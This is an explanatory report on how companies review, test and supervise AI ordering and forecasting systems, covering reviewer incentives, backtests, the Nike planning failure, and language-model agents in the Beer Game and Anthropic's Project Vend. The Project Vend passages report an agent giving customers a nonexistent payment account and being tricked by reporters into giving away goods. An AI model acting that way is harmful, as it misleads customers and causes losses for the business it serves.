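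Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's real past mistakes, which look like any other output. Invented errors are easier to produce but harder to get right, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept an order for 125 units instead of 120, while an order for 1,200 is obvious at a glance. The method still works if reviewers can only guess which items are planted, because they then have some reason to check everything, but it fails if they can easily spot every planted item.

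Yin and colleagues tested the method on a political survey and on protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. However, the reviewers were simulated, their effort followed an assumed formula, and the task was labelling data. Planted errors may be harder to use for supplier checks, because a company may have few past cases with a known answer.

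Random audits motivate reviewers less. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who approves everything unread will pass an average of 499 out of 500 audits. Auditing more orders does not make errors more common, so rewarding reviewers for passing audits leads to the same paradox. Audits are still useful for measuring the error rate, particularly among outputs that nobody reviews.

A company can also pay for the check itself. If it can see that a buyer has done €12 of checking, it can pay €12 whether errors are common or rare. In Huang and colleagues' model, such a reward led more workers to check the AI's output, and fewer did worse work with AI than without it. The size of the effect depended on the worker's ability.

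It is hard to find evidence that a reviewer can't produce without doing the work. A reviewer can tick a box without checking anything, so a better record might be a shelf count that the employee enters before the screen shows the system's figure, or a confirmation number from the supplier.

Bonuses can have side effects as well. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested a scheme in which the chance to earn a bonus depended on how confident the AI was. People and AI performed better together, but the work was more mentally demanding and people completed fewer tasks. The scheme could also lead people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better. A company that judged the scheme only by the number of errors caught would miss the good AI outputs that people changed and the extra time people spent. Managers could cancel out the benefit of any of these payments by punishing overrides that turn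 out badly.

### How better AI can lead to worse work

Some employees choose how much of a job to give to AI and how carefully to check the result. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task manually, give it to AI without checking the output, or give it to AI and check the output. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer usually has more to lose from a failure.

An example with the model's default rewards shows how better AI can make results worse. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and loses 1 to effort, so manual work is worth 3.5 on average. The worker can't spot the AI's errors, so checking its output is pointless. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing over the task is worth 3.1, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, handing over the task is worth 3.8,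 so the worker hands it over and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

The worker in this example has judged the AI's accuracy correctly and is not lazy or biased. The loss occurs because the AI is good enough to tempt the worker to hand over the task, but still worse at it than the worker. Once the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time, handing over the task improves the results even without checking. The finding therefore matters most for decisions where AI still performs worse than people, such as forecasts for new products at some retailers.

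The change can also be sudden. In the basic model, a small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing all the work by hand to doing none of it, so a manager who waits for review quality to decline gradually may get no warning. The change is smoother if handing over work becomes more burdensome for workers the more they hand over, which Huang and colleagues note may happen. They also find that tight time limits can rule out careful checking, and that workers who overestimate the AI hand over too much.

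The model suggests that training people to spot AI errors is often the cheapest way to bring their work up to standard. It also suggests that too little training may backfire, because a worker who becomes only slightly better at checking may start to delegate before they can check well enough to make delegation worthwhile. Huang and colleagues used the X-ray data only to show how a company could estimate the model's parameters, so these predictions remain untested.

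### When nobody reviews the output

Some outputs are best left without human review. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone outperformed people working with AI. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring describes a study in which giving radiologists an AI tool made little difference to their average performance, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight and overlooked that it often drew on the same information as their own.

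Moehring suggests automating decisions where the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. Cachon similarly values people who can judge which tasks AI handles reliably. Both suggestions fit the earlier example of 1,000 orders, where the company gained by reviewing only the new products. But both suggestions depend on knowing where the AI is weak, and a system's confidence can be wrong.

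The formula for one review also leaves out errors that affect many outputs at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's. If someone enters a supplier's delivery time as 3 days instead of 13, every order to that supplier will be wrong. A reviewer who finds the cause in one order can prevent the losses on all of them, so a check can be worth far more than that one order.

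A small sample is often enough to find such a fault. If the fault spoils half of all orders and a reviewer catches 60% of errors, checking ten random orders will reveal it about 97% of the time. A company that stops reviewing every order should therefore still sample a few each day, and more after any change to the model or its settings.

It may also need people who can do the work when the system fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skills:

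h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades. If people learn 50 times as fast as they forget, they must work half of all cases themselves when the AI fails 2% of the time, and 91% when it fails 0.2% of the time. *The Institutional Window* puts the share for radiologists above 90%.

Those figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. If a correct output teaches them even a tenth as much as a failure, the 91% falls to about 16% in the paper's model. A company would therefore need to measure how its own planners learn before using this formula to set a quota. A more modest step, suggested by Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, is to take the AI away from time to time to keep skills sharp.

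### Schemes for grading autonomy

Several published schemes aim to help companies decide how much an AI system may do alone. One, in a SupplyChainBrain article, grades uses of AI by the damage a failure would cause. The head of supply chain would give direct attention to a model that chooses between full and partial truckloads every day across a distribution network, while a team could, without central review, run a model that picks carton sizes. The article also recommends widening a model's authority in stages. For example, a model that moves from five variables to 15 would have to meet an accuracy threshold before it could use 30.

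This is a sensible start, but it grades outputs only by their stakes and ignores how often the system is wrong and whether a reviewer would notice. Small losses can also add up. A model that wastes €0.30 on each of 100,000 cartons a day costs the company €30,000 a day. Reviewing every carton would not be worthwhile, but an occasional audit would easily pay for itself. The article reports no test of the scheme.

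Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, developed a numerical score and tested it in a simulation. They argue that earlier schemes sort systems into a few broad levels and rely on subjective judgement. Their score uses records of what an AI agent did:

autonomy score = w₁·IR + w₂·(1 − CR)

IR is the share of tasks the agent created for itself, and CR is the share on which it consulted someone. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If an agent creates six of its ten tasks and consults a buyer on two, equal weights give a score of 0.7. A company could follow the score over time and investigate if an agent began to consult people less often.

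The test used the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory order from one another and try to keep costs down. Language model agents played all four roles in 240 simulated games. Trumpler and colleagues gave one agent at a time instructions for one of five levels of user involvement, from a user who drives every decision to one who only watches, and kept the other agents at the middle level.

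Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and wholesaler could easily have been due to chance. Trumpler and colleagues describe the overall link as weak and conclude that the score measures how a company divides up decisions, not how well the agent makes them. The games lasted only ten weeks, and the retailer met 29% of demand on average, partly because it began with 16 units while customers wanted 32 in the first four weeks, before any new order could arrive.

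No person took part in the games. A simple program approved every request the agents made, so the test could not show whether human review reduced costs or caught errors. In practice, the score would be the same whether a buyer examined each request carefully or approved them all unread. The score also counts every task equally, so an agent that asks about a €50 order and places a €500,000 order alone gets the same score as one that asks about the large order and places the small one alone.

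## What must developers test before and after release?

Developers have to test whether a system's orders are good before real money is at stake. The test results also give managers a first estimate of the system's error rate, which they need to decide what people should review.

Testing usually takes three steps, each closer to real use than the one before. A backtest runs the model on data from past periods that the developer kept out of its training. In a shadow run, the system works on live data, and the company records the outputs but does not use them. In a limited release, the company uses the outputs in a few shops or for a few products.

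| Step | Faults it can reveal | Evidence for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Duplicate deliveries, wrong units, outdated delivery times | A list of faults, corrections and remaining gaps |
| Backtest | A model that memorised its training data or does no better than a simple rule | Errors and costs by product group and season, beside those of the customer's current method |
| Shadow run | Broken data feeds, slow calculations, absurd or duplicate orders | Every output, beside the old method's output for the same case |
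| Limited release | Users who ignore the system, extra work for staff | Results in the trial shops and in similar shops without the system |
| Monitoring | Drift, failing data feeds | Live figures, alarm limits and the name of the person who responds |
| A way back | An old method that no longer runs | The record of a rehearsed switch, including how long it took |

### Data checks and backtests

Checking whether a figure measures what the model needs is harder than spotting a negative stock figure or a duplicate delivery, which software can do easily. CIO's *Future Results Not Guaranteed* describes what logistics executives at Procter & Gamble found when they studied demand for Pampers nappies. Shoppers bought them at a fairly steady pace, but when shops' orders rose moderately, distributors ordered more and raised their reserve stock. A model trained on the distributors' orders would mistake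 this amplification, known as the bullwhip effect, for demand. Cleaning the data would not help, because every order was real. Scotts, which makes garden products, improved its forecast accuracy by more than 30% in a year by using shops' sales data.

In a backtest, the developer might train the model on sales up to the end of March and forecast April, then add April to the training data and forecast May. The model must use only what the company knew at the time. If it uses April's actual weather instead of the weather forecast from 31 March, the test will overstate how accurate it will be in use. The developer must also test forecasts as far ahead as the real decision requires. If a company starts making shoes nine months before it delivers them, a good forecast for next week is little help.

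The developer should run a simple rule through the same test, such as predicting that sales will match last week's. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen and colleagues) cites 2023 work by Bonilla and colleagues in which machine learning did not consistently forecast better than classical statistics. A small gain may not cover the extra computing costs.

A backtest only shows how a system performs under the conditions in the periods it covers. Vicor, a maker of power converters, built a forecasting system in 1993 that extended past sales in a straight line. Its technology chief told CIO that the system was "reasonably good" while demand grew steadily, so it would have done well in a backtest on those years. It failed when the product mix grew and the downturn of the early 2000s began, and Vicor ended up with a huge surplus of stock.

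Testing a model on past data also can't show how others would react to its decisions. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook priced at $23 million by software that tracked competitors' prices. If two such programs respond to each other, they can keep pushing both prices up. A backtest would miss this because the competitor's recorded prices stay the same whatever the model charges. A fixed upper limit on prices would stop the escalation.

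### Why accuracy is not enough

As with planners' overrides, the cost of an error depends on its direction. If a missing unit costs a shop €5 and a surplus unit costs €1, a model that orders 10 units too few on each of two days costs the shop €100, while one that orders 10 too many on both days costs it €20, even though the two models have the same average error.

The most accurate order can even be the wrong one to place. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 130 units, an order of 100 has the smallest average miss, at 15 units. But an extra unit is worth ordering as long as the expected saving from avoiding a shortage exceeds the expected cost of a surplus. The cheapest order therefore covers demand with a probability of

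5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

Here that means ordering 120 units. The average miss rises to about 22 units, but the average cost falls from €45 to €25 a day.

Developers should therefore extend the backtest from forecasts to the resulting orders and add up the costs, for which they need the customer's own cost figures. Capacity limits can make forecast accuracy an even poorer guide. Cohen and colleagues point out that a small forecasting error can change a plan completely when decisions come in whole units. If a lorry holds 48 pallets, for example, a forecast of 49 instead of 47 means sending a second lorry.

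Some developers train models to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions instead of minimising forecasting error. According to Cohen and colleagues, this can reduce costs, but it takes a lot of computing and each model tends to suit only a narrow task. The model's forecast may also differ from expected demand. In the example, it might be 120 although average demand is 100. A planner who reads 120 as expected sales and adds safety stock will allow for the same risk twice, so the developer has to explain what the number means.

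### From a shadow run to a limited release

A shadow run tests both the model and its connections to other systems. It can reveal that a stock feed arrives two hours late or that the system proposes 1,200 units where the old method proposes 120. But it can't show how staff will respond to the outputs, because nobody acts on them during the run.

A pilot also has to test whether users follow the system's recommendations, since Zara's managers often ignored its pricing software even after a successful pilot. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding its inventory system more than 80% of the time a year after its introduction. When users override a system that often, a good backtest is a poor guide to its results in practice.

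The company should choose the trial shops at random and compare them with similar shops that keep the old method. If it picks its best-run shops, their staff may make up for the system's faults. Scarce stock can also distort the comparison. If the new system orders earlier and takes the last 500 units from the warehouse, the trial shops will do better partly because other shops do worse, and that part of the gain will disappear when every shop has the system.

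A small trial can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects 1% of shops, perhaps those with an unusual layout. A trial in 50 random shops has about a 60% chance of including none of them. In a chain of 10,000 shops, the same fault would affect about 100.

Some failures happen only after a full release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, reports that Starbucks scrapped NomadGo's AI tool for counting stock after a full national rollout. This was a failed rollout, not drift. Counting tools need especially careful testing because they can create false stock records, as in the earlier example.

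Macy's, the US department store chain, is expanding an AI forecasting tool for replenishment beyond its pilot. According to Stroh (2026), in *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*, the company wants to keep more products in stock and run more efficiently. A pilot should measure both, since a system can keep shelves full by ordering too much.

The software around an AI model can fail even when a company prepares. *Asda's supply chain woes bring lessons for IT project planning* (Saran, 2026) describes months of supply chain disruption at the British supermarket chain Asda after it introduced a new cloud-based ERP system, the software that runs a company's core records and processes. This was not an AI failure, but forecasting models often take data from an ERP system and send orders back through it.

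### Monitoring for drift

After release, developers have to track the direction of forecast errors as well as their size. Suppose a forecast misses by 10 units every day, half the time too high and half the time too low. Customers start buying 4 more units a day, but the model does not adjust. It now misses by 14 units when it is too low and 6 when it is too high, so the average error is still 10. But if each missing unit costs €5 and each surplus unit costs €1, the average cost rises from €30 to €38 a day.

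A monitor that tracks only the size of the errors would show no change, but tracking their direction would show the forecast running 4 units low on average. Detecting that shift for a single product takes time, because chance alone typically moves the average error over 25 days by about 2 units in either direction, and over 100 days by about 1. A developer who watches 100 shops together could detect the same shift in a day if the shops' errors were unrelated. But a hot Saturday affects all the shops at once, so an alarm should usually wait for more than one day of data.

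Empty shelves can hide drift because a shop can't sell more than it has. If the system orders 40 units and the shop sells all 40, the forecast looks perfect even if customers wanted 60. The developer should therefore monitor stock-outs too. For products with long delivery times, sales figures may arrive months after the order. Changes in the incoming data, such as a rise in missing records or prices outside the range in the training data, can give an earlier warning.

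### What went wrong in the pandemic

Retraining a model on recent data is a common remedy for drift, but it can make forecasts worse when the change is temporary. Suppose a shop normally sells 40 packs of toilet paper a day. Panic buying raises demand to 100 a day for a week, then demand falls to 20 while customers use up what they bought. A model that forecasts the average of the last seven days forecasts 40 when the panic starts, 60 too low. A week later it forecasts 100, 80 too high. A model that learns yearly patterns may also forecast another rush in the same week next year.

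Cohen and colleagues write that automated forecasting, replenishment and routing work well in steady conditions but falter in unexpected disruptions. They say COVID-19 showed how easily these systems fail without human judgement. When conditions fall outside a model's training data, its outputs can make the disruption worse. Cohen and colleagues present this as a general lesson and do not measure the cost of the failures.

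The problem had arisen before, during the SARS outbreak in Toronto, when the skin-care company Belvedere International sold more than a year's supply of one hand disinfectant in a month, according to CIO. To keep up, the company ran its assembly line 16 hours a day, six days a week, and changed its production of other goods.

Backtests cover only past events, so a developer can also test the system on invented ones, such as sales at twelve times the normal rate or a supplier that stops delivering for a month. These tests show whether the system places wild orders or hands the decision to a person.

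After its own failure, Vicor began producing one forecast from its software and another from its sales department. One customer kept placing the same order, so the software kept forecasting no change. A sales manager found that the customer was buying more of another supplier's parts for the same product and was about to expand production. Vicor therefore made more converters in time.

### A way back

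Before it releases a new system, the company needs a working alternative, a rule for when to switch to it, and a person with the authority to make the switch. The company also needs its own record of every order. Otherwise, it may return to the old method without knowing what is already on the way, and order it all again.

Switching back to the old method does not undo orders that suppliers have already accepted. It also does not help if the old method depends on the same faulty data, or if a pandemic has made its assumptions just as wrong. In those cases, people may have to place a smaller set of orders by hand for the most important products.

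### Nike's planning failure

Nike's problems with its forecasting software in 2000 and 2001 are unusually well documented because they led to an earnings warning and shareholder lawsuits. The software used older forecasting methods, not modern AI, but many of the faults involved data, connections between systems and preparation, which still matter.

Nike bought planning software from i2 Technologies. One program predicted demand, and another planned the manufacturing of specific products. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, Nike could have waited to install them with its new SAP business software, but it began in 1999 while still using its old systems. Connecting the programs to those systems required heavy customisation. i2's finance chief, Bill Beecher, told *CFO* magazine that Nike also chose not to use i2's template for the clothing industry.

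The system went live in June 2000. *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002) describes shareholders' allegations that the system sent duplicate orders for millions of unpopular shoes, such as the Air Garnett II, and ordered too few popular ones, such as the Air Force One. The shareholders also alleged that it lost order data after six to eight weeks, so Nike could not tell what it had ordered, and that Nike flew some shoes in at an extra $3.25 to $7.25 a pair. Judge King dismissed the complaint but allowed the shareholders to file again, without deciding whether these faults had occurred.

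The shareholders put the surplus of poorly selling shoes at up to $90 million and the shortage of popular ones at $80–100 million. CIO later reported $180 million in lost sales, which seems to combine the two, although surplus shoes are not lost sales. By April 2001 Nike had found buyers for 84% of the surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*. The often-quoted $400 million was the cost of the wider project. Nike told CIO that the i2 system cost about $10 million, though some observers thought it cost more.

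In February 2001 Nike cut its quarterly earnings forecast from $0.50–$0.55 a share to $0.34–$0.38. In its annual report, Nike blamed a 4.2% fall in US footwear sales, about $142 million, partly on the new planning system and partly on weaker demand, so the software's share of the drop is uncertain.

Each company initially stressed the other's part in the failure. Nike's finance chief told investors that the software had not performed as expected. Beecher said i2 was not "100 percent responsible" and that Nike's customisation had strained the software, but accepted that i2 could have directed the work more forcefully. Nike's technology chief, Gordon Steele, later told CIO that the company could probably have taken more time, and could have improved software quality and prepared planners better.

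The faults called for different testers:

| Reported or alleged fault | Who could have found it before release | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| i2's two programs used different rules and data formats | i2 | Pass the same sample data through both |
| Nike's data were too poor for the forecasts it wanted | Nike | Compare the records with actual orders and stock |
| Planners had too little training | Nike | Have planners complete a trial planning cycle |
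| One entry could take a minute, and the system often crashed | Both together | Run the customised system with Nike's old systems and full product list |
| The system duplicated some orders and ignored others | Both together | Compare its orders with the old method's in a shadow run |
| Order data disappeared after six to eight weeks | Both together | Run the system for longer than eight weeks |

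The claim about poor data comes from outside analysts, so it is less certain than Nike's own admission about training. The length of a shadow run matters because a four-week run would have missed the disappearing data. i2 could have found that its software deleted old orders, but Nike knew that its shoes took nine months to make and that planners would still need those records.

i2's experience elsewhere offered limited protection. It had about 1,000 customers, but the Los Angeles Times explains that when each customer has its own version of the software, only a handful of users may ever meet a particular bug. A customer should therefore ask for test results from its own version, with its own data.

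Nike released its SAP system more gradually. It started in Canada, which accounted for about $300 million of its $11 billion in sales, and added the other regions a year or more apart. US customer service staff received 140 to 180 hours of training, and employees could not use the system until they had finished the course. Steele told CIO that the first three releases caused no disruption.

### What the developer and customer should exchange

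Developers should give customers test results for the exact version they will use, including cases where the system performed badly and separate error rates for groups such as new products. They should also state the conditions they tested, such as the range of prices and delivery times, and repeat the tests after each update. Developers of systems built on language models should run each test several times because the outputs vary.

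In return, the customer has to tell the developer what shortages and surpluses cost, how far ahead it orders, and which events, such as a planned shop closure, are missing from its data. The law requires documentation for some AI systems, but for others the customer may have to require it in the contract.

The results must also reach someone who can stop the release. Nike's shareholders alleged that the managers running the project had complained to i2 before June 2000 about slow performance, the number of products and poor connections to Nike's other systems. King found that the shareholders' legal complaint did not explain how this knowledge had reached senior executives. If the allegation was right, Nike released the system after the project's managers had found several of the faults. A company can make this less likely by agreeing on pass marks with the developer before testing starts,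 such as no duplicate orders in a twelve-week shadow run, and by requiring a named executive to sign any exception.

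## Can AI agents place orders without approval of each one?

After a system passes its tests, the company still has to decide whether a person must approve every order. This matters most for AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and take actions such as comparing suppliers, negotiating prices and placing orders. In simulations, some agents manage stock at a lower average cost than teams of students. But the same agent can place very different orders in identical conditions, and agents running real shops have bought goods that nobody could use. Guardrails (fixed limits such as a spending cap) prevent some of the worst results and take far less staff time than approving each order, but they do little to prevent small orders for the wrong goods.

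### The Beer Game

The most detailed evidence comes from the Beer Game, the four-stage ordering exercise that Trumpler and colleagues used to test their autonomy score. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to make, and every other player decides how many to order from the next stage up the supply chain. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

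In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Each week, a case held in stock cost $0.50 and a case owed to a customer cost $1. Orders took one week to reach the supplier, and shipped beer took two weeks to arrive. Customers wanted 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

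Delivery delays make it hard to order the right amount. Suppose a retailer runs 4 cases short and orders 4 extra. Nothing arrives the next week, so the retailer orders 4 extra again, and again the week after. By the time the first delivery comes, the retailer has ordered 12 extra cases to fill a gap of 4, and the wholesaler has mistaken those orders for new demand. This is one cause of the bullwhip effect.

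Long and colleagues compared the agents with 12 groups of students at Georgia Tech, more than 100 people in all. In the best set-up, the agents' costs averaged 652, against 3,207 for the students, a reduction of 80%. That result comes from games of 20 weeks in which every agent also saw the current customer demand and had a spending cap. Without either aid, the same model averaged 728. (The paper's text credits these results to Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its results table labels them Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

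Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of several models. The demand, instructions and rules were the same every time.

| Model playing all four roles | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
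| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice as much as its average run, although the game was the same each time. A company that tested the agent only once could have seen a good run and released the agent.

### How strong is the comparison with students?

A few very bad games raise the students' average. Their 20-week costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. The best agents' costs were about 62% below that median, and the best student team nearly matched them. GPT-5 mini without any aids averaged 2,142, a third below the students' average, but seven of the 11 student teams in the comparison had lower costs. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose costs of 208,920 would have made the agents look even better.

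The students were also less consistent than the agents. Costs for the six teams counted in the 25-week game ranged from 1,583 to 14,755. But the teams were made up of different people, and a company can find out which planners are careful and give them the difficult products. It can't select agents this way, because their good and bad runs all came from the same model with the same instructions.

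Students may be a reasonable stand-in for professionals, since Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two groups got comparable results in the Beer Game. The study's bigger limitation is that it doesn't compare the agents with an ordinary reorder rule. Most companies considering an ordering agent already have software that applies such a rule at almost no cost per order, and an agent could beat every student and still do worse than that software.

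The game is also much simpler than a real supply chain. It has one product, accurate stock records, no alternative suppliers and a single change in demand, so good results in it don't show that an agent can cope with an inaccurate stock record or a supplier that stops answering.

Newer models may do better than these. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% in the 20-week game. But lower costs did not always bring steadier results. Of the models compared, GPT-4o mini had the smallest relative variation in cost, at 13%, because its costs were high every time. Llama 4 Maverick had much lower costs but the largest relative variation, at 46%. Developers therefore have to measure the variation of each new model rather than assume it has gone away.

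### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues define a second effect, agent bullwhip, which concerns how much the order for the same week differs between repeated runs of the same game. For stage k in week t, they compare its variance across runs with that of the stage below:

Ψ = variance of stage k's orders across runs / variance of stage k−1's orders across runs

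A ratio above 1 means that the agents' inconsistency grows as orders move up the chain. Suppose a developer runs the same game four times and looks at week 15:

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run 4 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 |

The variance of orders grows 9-fold from retailer to wholesaler (0.5 to 4.5) and 4-fold from wholesaler to distributor (4.5 to 18), or 36-fold over the two steps. Orders average 8 at all three levels, so a report of average orders would show no problem, but the distributor can't tell whether to staff its warehouse for 2 cases or 14.

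In the real runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a lot. The differences also grew over time at each stage. An unusual order in week 3, for example, changes the agent's stock in week 6, and the agent then responds to that change.

Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with customers who wanted exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, most of all upstream. Since demand never changed, the agents must have caused this variation, so smoother demand or better forecasts would not remove it.

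### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. Neither reduced the variation between runs, and taking the median answer gave similar results.

Voting works when a model usually gets the right answer, but it is much less useful when the model has no consistent way of making the decision. Suppose an agent has a 52% chance of counting the beer already on its way and ordering 8 cases, and a 48% chance of ignoring it and ordering 20. Even with 100 votes, the order for 20 cases would win about 31% of the time. If the agent ignored the incoming beer 80% of the time, voting would make it wrong almost every week. Long and colleagues found systematic mistakes of this kind, including overreaction to unfilled orders.

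They also offer a mathematical reason. In their simplified model, each stage forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order it received, and keeps enough stock to cover θ weeks of that forecast. The agent at stage j adds random variation of its own, with variance σⱼ². The resulting variance of orders at stage k is at least

2 × (σ₁²Γᵏ⁻¹ + σ₂²Γᵏ⁻² + … + σₖ²), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

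With θ = 3 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.69. If every agent adds a variance of 1, the minimum is 2 for the retailer and about 21 for the factory. If voting halved that variance, the minimums would fall to 1 and about 10, but the factory's would still be about ten times the retailer's. The model lets orders fall below zero and assumes that agents follow a fixed stock rule, which real language models may not do, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

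### Spending caps and further training

A spending cap is a cruder remedy, but it reduced costs. When Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, costs in the 20-week game fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the best-performing model, which had fewer panic orders to prevent. In the 25-week game, the cap cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%.

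The 25-week cap limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. Customers wanted 184 cases, so an agent could buy up to 368 if the budget is counted in cases. The researchers could set this limit easily because they had written the demand pattern themselves, but a company has to set it from a forecast. If it expects sales of 184 and customers want 400, the cap will leave the shelves empty, so someone needs the authority to raise it quickly. The cap also does not stop an agent from spending most of its budget in one week.

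Further training gave the best results. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on batches of simulated games with random demand, using a method called GRPO. It makes the model more likely to repeat orders that led to lower costs than the rest of the batch, and less likely to repeat costlier ones. Each order is scored on what happened from that week to the end of the game, so an order that looks cheap today but causes a shortage next month scores poorly. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and adding a cap brought little further improvement.

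This worked when one model learned from the experience of all four stages. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs made the agents do worse than with no training. In a real supply chain, the retailer, wholesaler and factory are usually different companies, and few would share their cost data to train a common model. A company acting alone can still cap its own agent's orders.

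Small changes to an agent's instructions or data can undo these gains. Asking agents to minimise a weighted average of shortage and stock costs, instead of total cost, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper describes the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but its results table shows that the same change raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and the best-performing model's by 70%. Advanced models also did worse when given five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it than when given only the current week's demand. A developer who rewords an instruction or adds a data feed therefore needs to repeat the whole set of runs.

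### A real shop run by an agent

Real customers and suppliers create problems that the Beer Game leaves out. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, stocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

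Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when it bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also told customers for a time to send payments to an account that did not exist, and it turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

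The agent had instructions not to order far more than about 30 of each product, the amount its storage could hold. This was only a written request, not a guardrail such as a purchasing system that rejects any order above 30.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item and gave it better research tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent look up the price and delivery time before answering a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

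Anthropic deliberately withheld access to a payment screen so that the agent had to check with a person before every purchase. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the agent could buy unsupervised. Anthropic does not say how many purchases that person refused.

Anthropic also tried having a second agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop all of the revenue on a sale. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. A company that replaces a human approver with a second copy of the same agent should expect the same problem.

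Some of the remaining errors involved little money. An employee proposed a contract to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, about $260 in total, and both agents were ready to agree. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents cancelled only after another employee told them about it.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the agent. The agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Most suppliers and customers will not try this hard to mislead an agent, but some could make money by doing so.

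### From a vending machine to a café

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Andon Labs went on to open shops and cafés run by agents within about a year. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

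Accounts of how these businesses perform differ. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks favourably. Four months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that described the company's San Francisco shop as empty of customers and losing money fast. Neither business has a similar human-run shop to compare it with, so the sales figures are weak evidence of how well the agents perform. The ordering mistakes are more informative, because the staff could recognise them at once.

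### Negotiating with suppliers

A negotiating agent can commit a company to prices and terms before placing any order. Walmart dealt with this by giving its software a narrow task. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada in which a chatbot from the vendor Pactum AI negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them and saved an average of 1.5%.

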